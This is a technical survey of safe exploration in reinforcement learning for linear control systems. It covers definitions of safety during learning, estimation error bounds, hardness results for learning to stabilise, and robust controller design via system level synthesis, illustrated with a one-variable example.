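# Safe exploration through robust reinforcement learning for linear control systems, and its limits in general Markov decision processes

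## Linear systems, Markov decision processes and what safety during learning means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by choosing actions, observing what happens and how good the result was, and adjusting its later choices. At first it does not know what its actions do, so it has to try some of them, which is called exploration. A bad action in a video game loses points, but on a helicopter or in a chemical plant it can break equipment or hurt someone. Safe exploration is the problem of learning without causing such damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines it as limiting the harm that arises from the learning process itself.

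Control engineers and learning theorists have a fairly complete method for safe exploration in systems with linear dynamics. They estimate the system from data, bound the error of the estimate, choose a controller that stabilises every system within the bound, and add a controlled amount of random input to keep learning. It is much less clear whether a comparable method exists for general decision problems, because several of these steps depend on linearity.

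### Two ways of writing down a system

The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a cost for each pair of state and action. Many authors use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy, which engineers call a controller, is a rule for choosing actions.

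A robot on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves has 400 state-action pairs, each with its own transition probabilities. The definition of an MDP does not require the probabilities of different pairs to be related, so a hundred safe moves north from one square are no evidence about moving north from the next square, which may lead to a drop.

A linear system is an MDP of a much more orderly kind. Its state x is a list of n real numbers, such as positions and speeds, its input u is a list of p real numbers, and it evolves as

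x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

where A and B are fixed matrices and w(t) is a random disturbance, here with mean zero and independent from one step to the next. Given x and u, the next state has the distribution of w shifted by Ax + Bu, which is all that an MDP requires. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, put the two notations side by side: reinforcement learners write a distribution over next states, while control engineers write a deterministic function plus a perturbation.

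The linear case differs from the grid in its number of unknowns. The n(n+p) entries of A and B describe the system at every state, including states it has never visited. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, expect the problem to be relatively easy because a learner can find out the dynamics from anywhere in the state space. This saves time and, more importantly for safety, lets the learner work out what would happen far from the origin while staying close to it.

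One small example will serve throughout:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

with a single number as state, a single number as input, and a Gaussian disturbance of variance 1. Think of x as the deviation of a temperature from its target, in a reaction that feeds on its own heat.

### Stability, cost and regret

With no input, the deviation grows by a fifth at each step. A deviation of 1 becomes about 6 after ten steps and 38 after twenty, even if no disturbance helps it along. The controller u = −kx pushes back in proportion to the deviation, and substituting it gives

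x(t+1) = (1.2 − k)x(t) + w(t).

This is the closed loop, the system and its controller treated as one system. Open-loop control instead applies a sequence of inputs fixed in advance, regardless of the state. Deviations die out when 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1, which means k is between 0.2 and 2.2. If k is below that range, the push is too weak to stop the growth, and if k is above it, each correction overshoots the target by more than the last.

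In general the controller is u = Kx, where the matrix K is the gain, and the closed loop is x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t) + w(t). The closed loop is stable when the spectral radius of A + BK, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. The state then returns towards zero if the disturbances stop, and stays bounded in mean square if they continue. In the example, the long-run variance of x is 1/(1 − (1.2 − k)²), which is 1.3 for k = 0.7 and 5.3 for k = 0.3.

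Many gains stabilise the system, so a designer needs a way to choose among them. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) problem is to minimise the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R weight deviation and effort. When A and B are known, the best controller is linear, and its gain comes from solving a matrix Riccati equation. With Q = R = 1 in the example, a gain k gives an average of (1 + k²)/(1 − (1.2 − k)²) per step. The minimum, J*, is about 1.95, at k ≈ 0.79.

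A learner that has yet to discover the right gain will pay more than this, and regret measures how much more:

Regret(T) = (total cost up to time T) − T·J*.

A learner that settled on k = 0.3 would incur an average cost of about 5.74 per step, so its regret would grow by 3.8 per step indefinitely. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average cost approaches the best possible. But regret is a sum, so the total can be acceptable even if the state makes one large excursion early on.

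### Four meanings of safety

The literature uses "safe" for at least four properties, and they come apart even in a system with one state variable.

Control engineers usually ask for stability first. A learner is safe in this sense if the closed loop stays stable under the controllers it uses while learning.

A separate requirement is to stay within limits, such as a maximum temperature or a maximum valve opening. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) lists limits on the state, limits on the input and stability as separate kinds of safety constraint. It also grades constraints by strength. A hard constraint holds at every step, a probabilistic one holds at each step with at least a stated probability, and a soft one only penalizes violations or bounds their expected total. Suppose x in the example must stay between −3 and 3. The table shows the long-run results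 of different gains, computed from the formulas above.

| Gain k | Factor 1.2 − k | Average cost per step | Share of steps outside ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 (unstable) | grows without bound | approaches 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.74 | 19% |
| 0.79 | 0.41 | 1.95 | 0.6% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2.44 | 0.27% |
| 2.1 | −0.9 | 28.5 | 19% |

At k = 0.3 the closed loop is stable but violates the limit in about one step in five. Even with k = 1.2, which cancels the system's own dynamics and leaves only the latest disturbance, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand steps is 93%. No controller can lower that chance, because each disturbance arrives after the input is set. A controller can therefore guarantee a hard limit only if the disturbances are bounded.

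With more than one state variable, a stable linear system can move far from the origin before decaying toward it, even without disturbances. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has spectral radius 0.5, but it maps the state (0, 1) to (10, 0.5) in a single step.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety by the ability to return. An exploring policy is safe if, whenever exploration is stopped, some other policy leads back to a home state with at least a chosen probability. A crashed helicopter cannot fly home, however small the penalty assigned to the crash. In the linear example, return is always possible if the input is unlimited, because u = −1.2x cancels any deviation at once. If the input is limited to between −1 and 1, then from any x above 5 even full effort leaves 1.2x − 1, which is larger than x, so the deviation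 keeps growing unless a disturbance happens to push it back. The dynamics are the same on both sides of 5, so the learner gets no warning when x crosses it.

The fourth meaning is low expected cost. The designer attaches a cost to harmful events and requires that its expected total stay below a threshold. This is often the most convenient form to optimise, but it is weak, since the average over many uneventful runs can be low even if a rare run ends in disaster. The controller with the lowest cost is also not always the best at staying within a limit. The LQR gain of 0.79 has a lower cost than k = 1.2 but leaves the permitted band more than twice as often.

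### Choosing what works for every plausible system

All the gains so far came from knowing the number 1.2. Suppose instead that the learner knows only the form x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t), and that its data give an estimate of 0.9 for a, with an error of at most 0.4. Then a lies between 0.5 and 1.3. This interval is the uncertainty set, meaning all the systems that the data and prior knowledge still allow.

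The simplest approach is to ignore the interval and use the certainty-equivalent controller, which would be best if the estimate were exact. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) treats it as a useful baseline that may work well when the model is close to the truth, but it can also fail. If effort is weighted ten times as heavily as deviation (Q = 1, R = 10), the best gain for a = 0.9 is about 0.194. The true system needs a gain above 0.2 to be stable, so the closed loop has a factor of 1.006 and the state drifts away, slowly enough that an operator might not notice for a while. In simulations by Dean and colleagues, designs that treated the estimated model as exact frequently produced unstable closed loops, even with plenty of data.

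A robust controller has to work for every system in the uncertainty set. In the example this means 0.3 < k < 1.5, and any such gain stabilises the true system without the learner ever knowing which system that is. For the matrix case Dean and colleagues write the aim as a problem of minimising the largest cost:

minimise over controllers the maximum, over ‖Δ_A‖ ≤ ε_A and ‖Δ_B‖ ≤ ε_B, of the LQR cost for A = Â + Δ_A, B = B̂ + Δ_B.

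Here Â and B̂ are the estimates, ε_A and ε_B are the bounds on their errors, and ‖·‖ measures the size of a matrix. An unstable closed loop has infinite average cost, so a controller whose worst-case cost is finite stabilises every system in the set.

The guarantee holds only if the set contains the true system. When the error bounds come from statistics, they hold with a stated probability, and so does the guarantee. The set must also be small enough for one controller to stabilize every system in it. If the interval for a has width 2 or more, no single gain works for every value in it. So the learner needs some data or prior knowledge before it can be safe. The analysis by Dean and colleagues gets its data from repeated short experiments that start at rest and apply random inputs. The stability guarantee covers the resulting controller but not the experiments.

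Planning for the worst case does not by itself involve learning. A classical robust controller, as Brunke and colleagues describe it, stays fixed after the initial design, whereas an adaptive controller changes with the data. Robust planning protects against uncertainty about the system, with some loss of performance, but does not reduce that uncertainty. Running a robust controller may not produce useful data either. If the effect b of the input is unknown as well, the rule u = −kx with a fixed k reveals only the combination a − bk, however long the experiment lasts, so the learner has to add some random input to tell a from b. Safe exploration for linear systems therefore has to combine worst-case planning with data collection, and each limits the other.

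### Where the ideas come from

Adaptive control, the older of the parent fields, took shape in the 1960s. Vernade and colleagues recount that engineers in aerospace and process control wanted feedback systems that would adjust to uncertain or changing dynamics, and that early successes with high-performance aircraft and industrial plants raised great hopes. Much of the classical theory was asymptotic, establishing that a controller would converge or remain stable in the long run but providing little information about its behavior in the first hundred steps.

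Around 2000, two groups combined robust control with reinforcement learning, with different aims. In *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, Kretchmar (2000) aimed to keep the system stable during learning. He kept a conventional controller in place and let a neural network add corrections to its output. He treated the network's nonlinear parts and the changes in its weights as bounded uncertainties, and computed a region of weights that kept the closed loop stable. The network could learn freely inside that region. Anderson, Kretchmar and colleagues (2001) published a journal version, *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability*.

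In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto and Doya aimed to make the finished controller robust. They trained it against an adversary that learned to apply the worst disturbance, an idea from H-infinity control, the branch of robust control that limits how far disturbances can amplify errors. After training on a 1 kg pendulum, their controller could also swing up a 3 kg pendulum with thirty times the friction, which a standard learner failed to do. However, the standard learner needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. In their linear test, learning began from a stabilising controller that the researchers had designed beforehand, so the method assumed safety during learning.

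Learning theorists approached the subject by studying regret. In *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011) proved what they believed to be the first regret bound for the LQR problem with unknown dynamics, of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm also builds a set of plausible systems, but it acts optimistically, as though the most favourable member were the true system. With the interval from 0.5 to 1.3 and equal weights on deviation and effort, the algorithm would plan for a = 0.5 and use a gain of about 0.27. That gain fails to stabilise a system with a = 1.3, which the data have not ruled out. The same kind of set can thus serve fast learning or caution, depending on which member the planner picks.

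The term "safe exploration" was already in use when Amodei and colleagues (2016) listed it as a research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and called it arguably the most studied on their list. Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. They argued that such rules work only when the possible failures are few and known in advance, and a program that runs a power grid could fail in too many ways. One remedy they discuss is to let the system explore freely inside a region where it can recover from even the worst action, and they remark that this seems related to H-infinity control.

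## Estimating an unknown linear system from its own run

A robust controller needs an estimate of A and B and a bound on the error of that estimate. Both come from a record of states and inputs. At each step the learner notes the state x(t), the input u(t) and the state x(t+1) that followed. Least squares then picks the matrices that best reproduce these transitions:

(Â, B̂) = the A and B that minimise Σ ‖x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t)‖².

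This is ordinary linear regression. The n + p numbers in x(t) and u(t) are the explanatory variables, x(t+1) is the outcome, and the disturbance w(t) takes the place of measurement error. The estimate is easy to compute, but its error is harder to analyse than in a textbook regression because the transitions in a single run depend on one another. For example, w(3) is the error in the step from x(3) to x(4), but it also shifts x(4), whose entries are explanatory variables in the next step.

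### An error bound from repeated runs

Dean and colleagues avoid this dependence by throwing data away. They start the system from rest N times, drive it for T steps with independent Gaussian inputs of variance σ_u², and keep only the last transition of each run. These N transitions are independent. If the disturbances have variance σ_w² and N is at least 8(n+p) + 16 log(4/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ both of these bounds hold:

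‖Â − A‖ ≤ 16σ_w / √λ_min(σ_u²GGᵀ + σ_w²FFᵀ) × √((n+2p) log(36/δ) / N)

‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ 16(σ_w/σ_u) × √((n+2p) log(36/δ) / N)

Here G is the matrix [A^(T−1)B, …, AB, B] and F is [A^(T−1), …, A, I].

The square root at the end of each line is the usual statistical rate, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the error. The term n + 2p reflects the number of parameters. A and B have n(n+p) entries and each transition supplies n numbers, so any method needs at least about n + p transitions. Lowering the failure probability δ from 5% to 0.05% widens the bounds by only 30%. The ratio σ_w/σ_u compares the disturbances with the inputs, so larger inputs give a better estimate of B.

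GGᵀ and FFᵀ are Gramians, matrices that measure how far the inputs and the disturbances move the state in each direction. The smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, corresponds to the direction in which the state moves least, where the effect of A is hardest to estimate. Suppose the input drives one state variable, which passes on a tenth of its value to a second. The second variable barely moves in response, so the data contain little information about how it affects the rest of the system. If disturbances act in every direction, λ_min is at least σ_w², which keeps the bound on A finite even in directions the inputs barely affect. The bound on B contains no Gramian because the learner sets u directly.

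The proof starts from the regression error, (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀW, where the rows of Z hold the states and inputs and the rows of W hold the disturbances. Dean and colleagues rescale Z so that every explanatory variable has variance 1. One lemma shows that the smallest eigenvalue of the rescaled ZᵀZ is at least N/4 with high probability. A second lemma bounds the size of the rescaled ZᵀW by 4σ_w√N times terms for dimension and confidence. Dividing the second bound by the first gives the factor 16σ_w/√N, and undoing the rescaling brings in the Gramian.

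The constants are too large for practical use. In the running example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with inputs and disturbances of variance 1, 100 runs and δ = 5%, the bound on the error in b, whose true value is 1, is 7.1. The actual standard error is about 0.1. Dean and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the Gramian with the states and inputs the learner recorded, which gives a bound of about 0.49 in the same experiment. This version also requires independent transitions, so it discards most of each run.

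For practical work, Dean and colleagues propose estimating the error by simulation, using a method called the bootstrap. The learner treats Â and B̂ as the true system, simulates the whole experiment with fresh random inputs and disturbances, fits a new model to the simulated data, and records how far the new model is from Â and B̂. After many repetitions, it uses the 95th percentile of these distances as the error bound. The method uses every transition and avoids the inflated constants of the proven bounds. But the stated probability is only approximate, and a poor first estimate makes the simulation misleading. For systems where failure would have grave consequences, they recommend the proven bounds instead.

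### Learning from one uninterrupted run

An operator can rarely reset a running plant to rest a hundred times, so the data often have to come from a single run. Earlier proofs for single runs mostly relied on mixing, which means that the influence of a stable system's past states fades over time. This lets an analyst treat samples far apart in time as nearly independent. The influence fades slowly when the spectral radius is close to one, so these bounds get worse as the system approaches instability, and they fail when the spectral radius reaches one.

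Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, showed that this picture is backwards. They consider a system without inputs, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + w(t), whose spectral radius is at most one, and observe it for T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the least-squares error is at most

C / √(T λ_min(Γ_k)) × √(n log(n/δ) + log det(Γ_T Γ_k⁻¹)),

where C is a fixed constant and Γ_k = I + AAᵀ + … + A^(k−1)(A^(k−1))ᵀ is the Gramian of the disturbances over k steps. The argument divides the run into blocks. Whatever the state at the start of a block, the disturbances inside it move the state in every direction by an amount that Γ_k bounds from below on average. The blocks need not be independent for this. Longer blocks capture more movement but leave fewer of them, so k can grow only while T/k stays above a multiple of the terms under the second square root. A more general theorem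 in the same paper extends the approach to other series with linear responses.

For a system with one state variable they work out how fast the error in a shrinks, up to constants and the confidence term:

| Size of a | Error after T steps |
|---|---|
| clearly below 1 | √((1 − \|a\|)/T) |
| very close to 1 | 1/T |
| above 1 | 1/\|a\|^T |

Unstable systems are therefore the easiest to estimate, because their states soon become much larger than the disturbances. After 50 uncontrolled steps of the running example, an initial deviation of 1 has grown to about 9,100, and the error in a is on the order of 1/9,100. This growth makes the estimate more precise but also makes the run more dangerous. A controller that keeps the state small limits the danger, but it also weakens the signal available for estimating a.

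### Why feedback alone is not enough

If b is unknown too, a fixed gain k causes a worse problem than a weak signal, because the data determine only a − bk. Under u = −x, the system with a = 1.2 and b = 1 follows x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + w(t), and so does the system with a = 0.7 and b = 0.5. In the regression, the column for u is the column for x with its sign reversed, so ZᵀZ has no inverse and least squares has no unique answer.

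Confusing the two systems does no harm while the gain stays at 1, which stabilises both, but it matters once the learner tries to improve the gain. With equal weights on deviation and effort, the best gain for the second system is about 0.39. That gain gives a cost of about 3.3 per step on the first system, where the optimum is 1.95. A gain of 2.5 stabilises the second system, with a factor of −0.55, but makes the state of the first diverge, with a factor of −1.3.

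*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) shows in general that, for any matrix Δ of the same shape as B, the systems (A, B) and (A − ΔK, B + Δ) have the same closed loop under u = Kx, since the two changes cancel.

Exploration noise removes the ambiguity. If the learner applies u = −x + η, where η is noise drawn independently of the state, the next state is 0.2x + bη + w, and the learner can estimate b from the response to η. With η of variance 1, 64 steps give a standard error of 0.125, so b = 1 and b = 0.5 are four standard errors apart. If the standard deviation of η is only 0.1, the same precision takes 6,400 steps. How much noise to add, and when to reduce it, depends on how much it degrades control.

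Independent Gaussian noise is the usual choice of input because it moves the state in all directions without any knowledge of the system, but it can waste samples in high dimension. *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) considers the problem of identifying the true system from a set of candidates. When the dimension is large, its lower bound on the number of samples is much larger for Gaussian noise than for the best possible input. But the best input depends on the true system, which the learner does not yet know.

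### The cost of starting without a controller

The controller u = −x was safe in the example because it happened to stabilise the true system. Most guarantees for learning controllers still assume that the designer can supply a stabilising controller at the start. For example, the method in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) begins from a good initial guess, and a learner without one must first run a separate warm-up procedure.

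Suppose there is no such controller and the learner only watches the running example, starting from rest. The standard deviation of the state passes 3 at the fifth step and is about 13,700 after 50 steps. A learner with a single state variable could stop long before that, since a few transitions give a rough estimate. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024) explain in *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* that with n state variables, a method that estimates the whole system needs at least about n steps to explore all n dimensions, and in that time an unstable state can grow exponentially in n.

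*Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chen and Hazan, 2020) gave the first computationally efficient algorithm with a regret guarantee for a learner that has a single run and no stabilising controller. The optimistic algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári also needed no initial controller, but could take exponential computing time. In Chen and Hazan's setting, the learner knows only bounds on the size of A and B and on how readily the inputs can steer the state. An adversary may choose the disturbances, which have size at most 1.

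The algorithm first applies a very large input on one channel, then no input for k steps, where k is the number of steps the inputs need to reach every direction of the state space. The response is much larger than the disturbances and the remaining effects of earlier inputs. Dividing the successive states by the size of the input gives one column each of B, AB, A²B and so on. The algorithm repeats this for every channel, with a larger input each time, and then solves linear equations to find A. It then uses convex optimisation to find a controller that stabilises the true system, and runs that controller until the state is small again.

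For the LQR problem the regret is at most 2^O(L log L) plus a term that grows as √T, where L is the sum of the system's dimensions and the bounds on its parameters. The first term comes from the start of the run and can be enormous. For the running example with disturbances of at most 1, the algorithm's formulas give a first input of around 10¹⁶, although an input of 100 from rest would be enough to estimate b to within 1%. The constants are so large because the proof has to cover every system within the assumed bounds, and nobody would apply such inputs to a real plant. Chen and Hazan leave open whether exponentially large inputs are necessary.

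Exponential regret is provably unavoidable in the worst case. The proof uses the system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t), where A is a d × d matrix with random Gaussian entries. It has no disturbances, and the input acts on every state variable directly. Someone who knew A could set u = −Ax and bring the state to zero in one step. A learner that does not know A has, by step t, seen its effect in at most 2t directions. In the remaining directions A is still random, so part of the next state is unpredictable whatever input the learner picks. With high probability, the squared length of that part at least doubles at each step. After d/8 steps, the squared length of the state is at least 2^(d/8 − 1), which for d = 400 is about 6 × 10¹⁴.

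This learner does not need much data. Without disturbances, d well-chosen transitions would determine A exactly. The state grows too large before they arrive.

### Systems that need exponentially many samples

Tsiamis and colleagues found a separate difficulty, which is that learning can require a huge number of samples even when the system does not explode. They let the learner explore freely within a limit σ_u² on the average squared input, and require only that it end up with a stabilising gain. The system does not explode because they assume the spectral radius of A is at most one.

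The hard class depends on the controllability index κ, the smallest k for which [B, AB, …, A^(k−1)B] has rank n. With a single input, κ equals n. A suitable rotation of the coordinates turns any controllable system into a chain, in which the inputs drive a first group of state variables, that group drives a second, and so on through κ groups. Tsiamis and colleagues call the system μ-robustly coupled if every link in the chain, including the one from the input, has strength at least μ, measured by its smallest singular value. For the class of all μ-robustly coupled systems with dimension n, index κ and μ < 1, any algorithm that succeeds with probability 1 − δ on every member needs N samples with

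Nσ_u² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1−μ)/μ)² log(1/(3δ)).

For μ = 0.5, δ = 5% and inputs of variance 1, this is about 250,000 samples when κ = 10 and about 260 billion when κ = 20.

The proof uses two systems that differ only in one sign. In both, the input enters at one end of a chain and is multiplied by μ at every link. The variable at the other end neither grows nor decays by itself, and the signal is added to it in one system and subtracted from it in the other. A gain that stabilises one system fails to stabilise the other, so the learner has to find the sign. But only μⁿ of the learner's input reaches this last variable, which is the only one that disturbances act on.

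Long chains are the cause. The same paper shows that, under robust coupling, the required number of samples is at most exponential in κ, so when chains are short enough that κ grows no faster than log n, a number polynomial in n suffices. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) had already used κ to classify how hard systems are to identify.

Regret can also grow exponentially with κ for the opposite reason. In a chain of integrators, where each variable adds up the values of the one before it, small inputs build up into very large states, so even mild exploration causes high regret. Tsiamis and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound on regret of order 2^((κ−1)/2)·√(T/n) over systems very close to the robustly coupled class. Starting with a good controller does not remove this exponential growth.

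Their bound on samples relied on disturbances that left most of the chain untouched. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem can remain hard even when disturbances act in every direction. It constructs two systems with the same A, which has one unstable eigenvalue r > 1 and links of strength v < (r−1)/2. The systems differ in a single entry of B, by only 2(2v/(r−1))ⁿ, yet no single gain K stabilises both. With r = 1.2, v = 0.05 and n = 10, the entries differ by 0.002, and telling the systems apart with 95% confidence takes about a million samples when inputs and disturbances are equally strong. In the paper's simulations, only that entry was unknown, which makes the estimation trivial, but the run length needed to stabilise the system in 90% of trials still grew exponentially with n.

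This makes robust control difficult, because it needs one controller that works for every system in the uncertainty set. Here, no such controller exists until the set is exponentially small.

*Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier, 2026) weakens this conclusion by allowing controllers with memory, whose input depends on past states as well as the present one. If two one-dimensional systems are each unstable and have the same b, a fixed gain can stabilise both only if their values of a differ by less than 2. Remembering one past state raises this limit to 4. Some controller with memory also stabilises both systems of the 2023 pair, so a learner that can use such a controller need not tell them apart. The proof does not construct that controller or show how much memory it needs.

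If a = 1.2 and b is either 1 or −1, no linear controller stabilises both systems, even with memory. The same holds for an unstable version of the pair that Tsiamis and colleagues used, but the exponential bound for that kind of pair still depends on disturbances that do not act on most of the chain. So neither pair shows that a learner that may use memory needs exponentially many samples when disturbances act in every direction.

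### What prior knowledge can replace the first controller

These lower bounds all concern the worst system in a class, but real systems often have structure that a learner can exploit. For example, a large system may have many state variables but only a few unstable modes, which are independent patterns of motion that grow when left alone. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm first lets such a system run without input. The unstable modes soon dominate the state, so the recorded states lie close to the subspace that those modes span, and the algorithm finds this subspace using a singular value decomposition. It then estimates the dynamics within the subspace, probes each input channel, and designs a controller for the unstable part only.

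With k unstable modes, the state stays below 2^O(k log n) until the controller takes over, whereas earlier methods could let it reach a size exponential in n. This does not contradict Chen and Hazan's result, because almost all the modes of their random matrix are unstable. The improvement is very large for a system with a thousand variables and two unstable modes, although the state still grows freely during the first stage.

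*Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) applies the same idea to policy search, which adjusts the gain without first building a full model. The number of samples grows roughly as k² times the number of inputs, plus a term proportional to n, whereas a search over the full state space would need about n² times the number of inputs. But the method uses repeated runs and data from the adjoint system, which is the original system with A transposed, and an operator with one physical plant may have neither.

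*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2025) comes closest to removing the need for an initial stabilising controller in a single run. It draws on model-reference adaptive control, an older technique that steers an unknown system towards the behaviour of a stable model chosen in advance. At every step, the learner compares the predicted next state with the measured one, corrects its parameters in proportion to the error, and moves them back into a known permitted range if they leave it. The state remains bounded in a probabilistic sense without exploration noise. The learner later adds sinusoidal inputs to improve its estimates, and its regret is comparable to that of methods that start with a stabilising controller.

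The designer must know limits on the unknown parameters and, in the standard case, the sign of each input's effect. In the running example, this means knowing an upper limit on |a|, that b is positive, and a range for its size. With more state variables, the unknown part of the dynamics must also act only where the inputs act, so that a suitable input could cancel it. This rules out both hard pairs, the first because the unknown sign is at the far end of the chain from the input, and the second because the direction in which the input pushes is uncertain. Even where the condition holds, the theorem establishes only that the state stays bounded, not that it stays within a limit the designer chooses, such as the band from −3 to 3.

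## Designing a controller that stabilises every plausible system

The estimates Â and B̂ and their error bounds ε_A and ε_B define a set of plausible systems. The controller must stabilise all of them at a reasonable cost. Minimising the largest cost over this infinite set exactly is computationally intractable, so Dean and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it instead. They derive the bound with system level synthesis, a method in which the designer chooses the closed-loop behaviour directly and then works out the controller that produces it.

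### Describing the closed loop by its responses

Suppose the system starts at rest under u = Kx. The closed loop multiplies the effect of each disturbance by A + BK at every step, so the state is a sum over past disturbances:

x(t) = w(t−1) + (A + BK)w(t−2) + (A + BK)²w(t−3) + …

The gain K appears in ever higher powers, which makes the search for a good K nonconvex. For example, the average of two stabilising gains might not stabilise the system.

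System level synthesis solves for the coefficients in this sum instead of K. The matrix Φx(k) maps a disturbance to its effect on the state k steps later, and Φu(k) maps it to its effect on the input at that time. Together, the two sequences are called the system response. For a fixed gain, Φx(k) = (A + BK)^(k−1) and Φu(k) = KΦx(k), but a linear controller with memory also has a system response. In the running example with u = −x, a single disturbance of 1 produces the states 1, 0.2, 0.04, … and the inputs −1, −0.2, −0.04, ….

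The designer cannot choose the two sequences freely, because they have to obey the dynamics:

Φx(1) = I and Φx(k+1) = AΦx(k) + BΦu(k).

In the example, 1.2 × 1 − 1 = 0.2. These equations are affine, meaning linear apart from a constant term, so any average of two valid responses is also valid. Averaging the responses for k = 1 and k = 0.5 gives the states 1, 0.45, 0.265 and so on. No fixed gain produces this sequence, because the state after 0.45 would then be 0.45² = 0.2025, but a controller with memory does. By a theorem that Dean and colleagues take from earlier work, every stable pair of sequences that satisfies the equations is the response of some stabilising controller.

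To run that controller, the learner first finds the latest disturbance by subtracting from the measured state the part that earlier disturbances account for. It then computes the input as the sum of Φu(k)w(t−k) over k. In operator notation this is K = ΦuΦx⁻¹, where Φx⁻¹ recovers the disturbances from the states and Φu turns them into inputs. For the response with u = −x, Φu = −Φx, so the formula gives K = −1.

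The average cost is also simple in these variables. If the disturbances have variance 1 in every direction, it equals

Σ over k of trace(Φx(k)ᵀQΦx(k)) + trace(Φu(k)ᵀRΦu(k)),

which is a convex quadratic function. For u = −x with equal weights it is 2 × (1 + 0.04 + 0.0016 + …), or about 2.08.

### How a model error enters the loop

The learner does not know A and B, so it can only choose responses that satisfy the equations for Â and B̂. Let z stand for a shift of one step forward in time. The equations then take the compact form

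(zI − Â)Φx − B̂Φu = I.

With the true matrices in place of the estimates, the left side no longer equals I:

(zI − A)Φx − BΦu = I + Δ, where Δ = (Â − A)Φx + (B̂ − B)Φu.

To find the effect of Δ, let v be the disturbances that the controller computes from the measured states. These differ from the true disturbances w, because the controller uses the estimated model and so counts the errors of the model as disturbances. By construction x = Φx v and u = Φu v. Substituting both into the true dynamics gives (I + Δ)v = w, and therefore

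x = Φx(I + Δ)⁻¹w and u = Φu(I + Δ)⁻¹w.

The true closed loop thus behaves like the planned one, except that the factor (I + Δ)⁻¹ first distorts the disturbances. Rewriting the equation as v = w − Δv shows how this can become unstable. The model error changes v, the controller reacts to v, and the reaction produces further model error. Repeated substitution gives

v = w − Δw + Δ²w − Δ³w + …

If Δ makes every signal smaller, the terms shrink towards zero and the sum stays finite. The controller therefore stabilises the true system when ‖Δ‖ < 1, which is the small-gain condition. Here ‖Δ‖ is the H-infinity norm, the largest ratio of the size of Δ's output to the size of its input, where a signal's size is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

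If only A is uncertain, ‖Δ‖ is at most ε_A‖Φx‖, so a loop that strongly amplifies disturbances tolerates little error. Suppose the closed-loop matrix is the one from the introduction, with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). Its spectral radius is 0.5, but ‖Φx‖ is about 40, so the small-gain condition allows an error of only 0.0249. This limit is nearly tight, because changing the zero to 0.025 moves an eigenvalue to 1.

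### The optimisation problem

The learner cannot compute Δ, which depends on the true system, but it can bound it. For any α between 0 and 1, Dean and colleagues show that ‖Δ‖ is at most H, the norm of (ε_A/√α)Φx stacked on top of (ε_B/√(1−α))Φu. The number α divides the allowance between errors in A and errors in B. Since (I + Δ)⁻¹ enlarges signals by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ‖Δ‖), the square root of the true cost is at most the square root of the cost on the estimated system divided by 1 − H. The design problem is then to

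minimise √(cost on the estimated system) / (1 − γ)

over γ in [0, 1) and stable responses Φx and Φu, subject to (zI − Â)Φx − B̂Φu = I and H ≤ γ.

The number γ limits how strongly the loop may amplify model errors. A small γ forces a cautious controller, while a γ near 1 allows a lower cost on the estimated system but gives a weaker bound on the true cost. For a fixed γ the problem is convex, so the learner can solve it for several values and keep the best result. Any responses that meet the constraints yield a controller that stabilises every system in the set, even if the solver stops before reaching the optimum.

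Φx and Φu are infinite sequences, so a computer needs a finite version of the problem. One option is to keep the first L terms of each sequence and add the size of the remainder to H. For a stable loop, the remainder shrinks exponentially as L grows, so L needs to grow only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

The other option is to allow only fixed gains and solve a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which certain matrices must have no negative eigenvalues. For each γ, it minimises

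[trace(QX) + trace(RW)] / (1 − γ)²

over the matrices X, W and Z and the number α, and requires that neither of these two symmetric matrices has a negative eigenvalue:

- the matrix with rows (W, Z) and (Zᵀ, X);
- the matrix with rows (X − I, ÂX + B̂Z, 0, 0), ((ÂX + B̂Z)ᵀ, X, ε_A X, ε_B Zᵀ), (0, ε_A X, αγ²I, 0) and (0, ε_B Z, 0, (1−α)γ²I).

The gain is K = ZX⁻¹. The matrix X bounds the long-run covariance of the state on the estimated system and certifies that H is at most γ. Using the same X for both bounds keeps the problem convex but can exclude some good gains.

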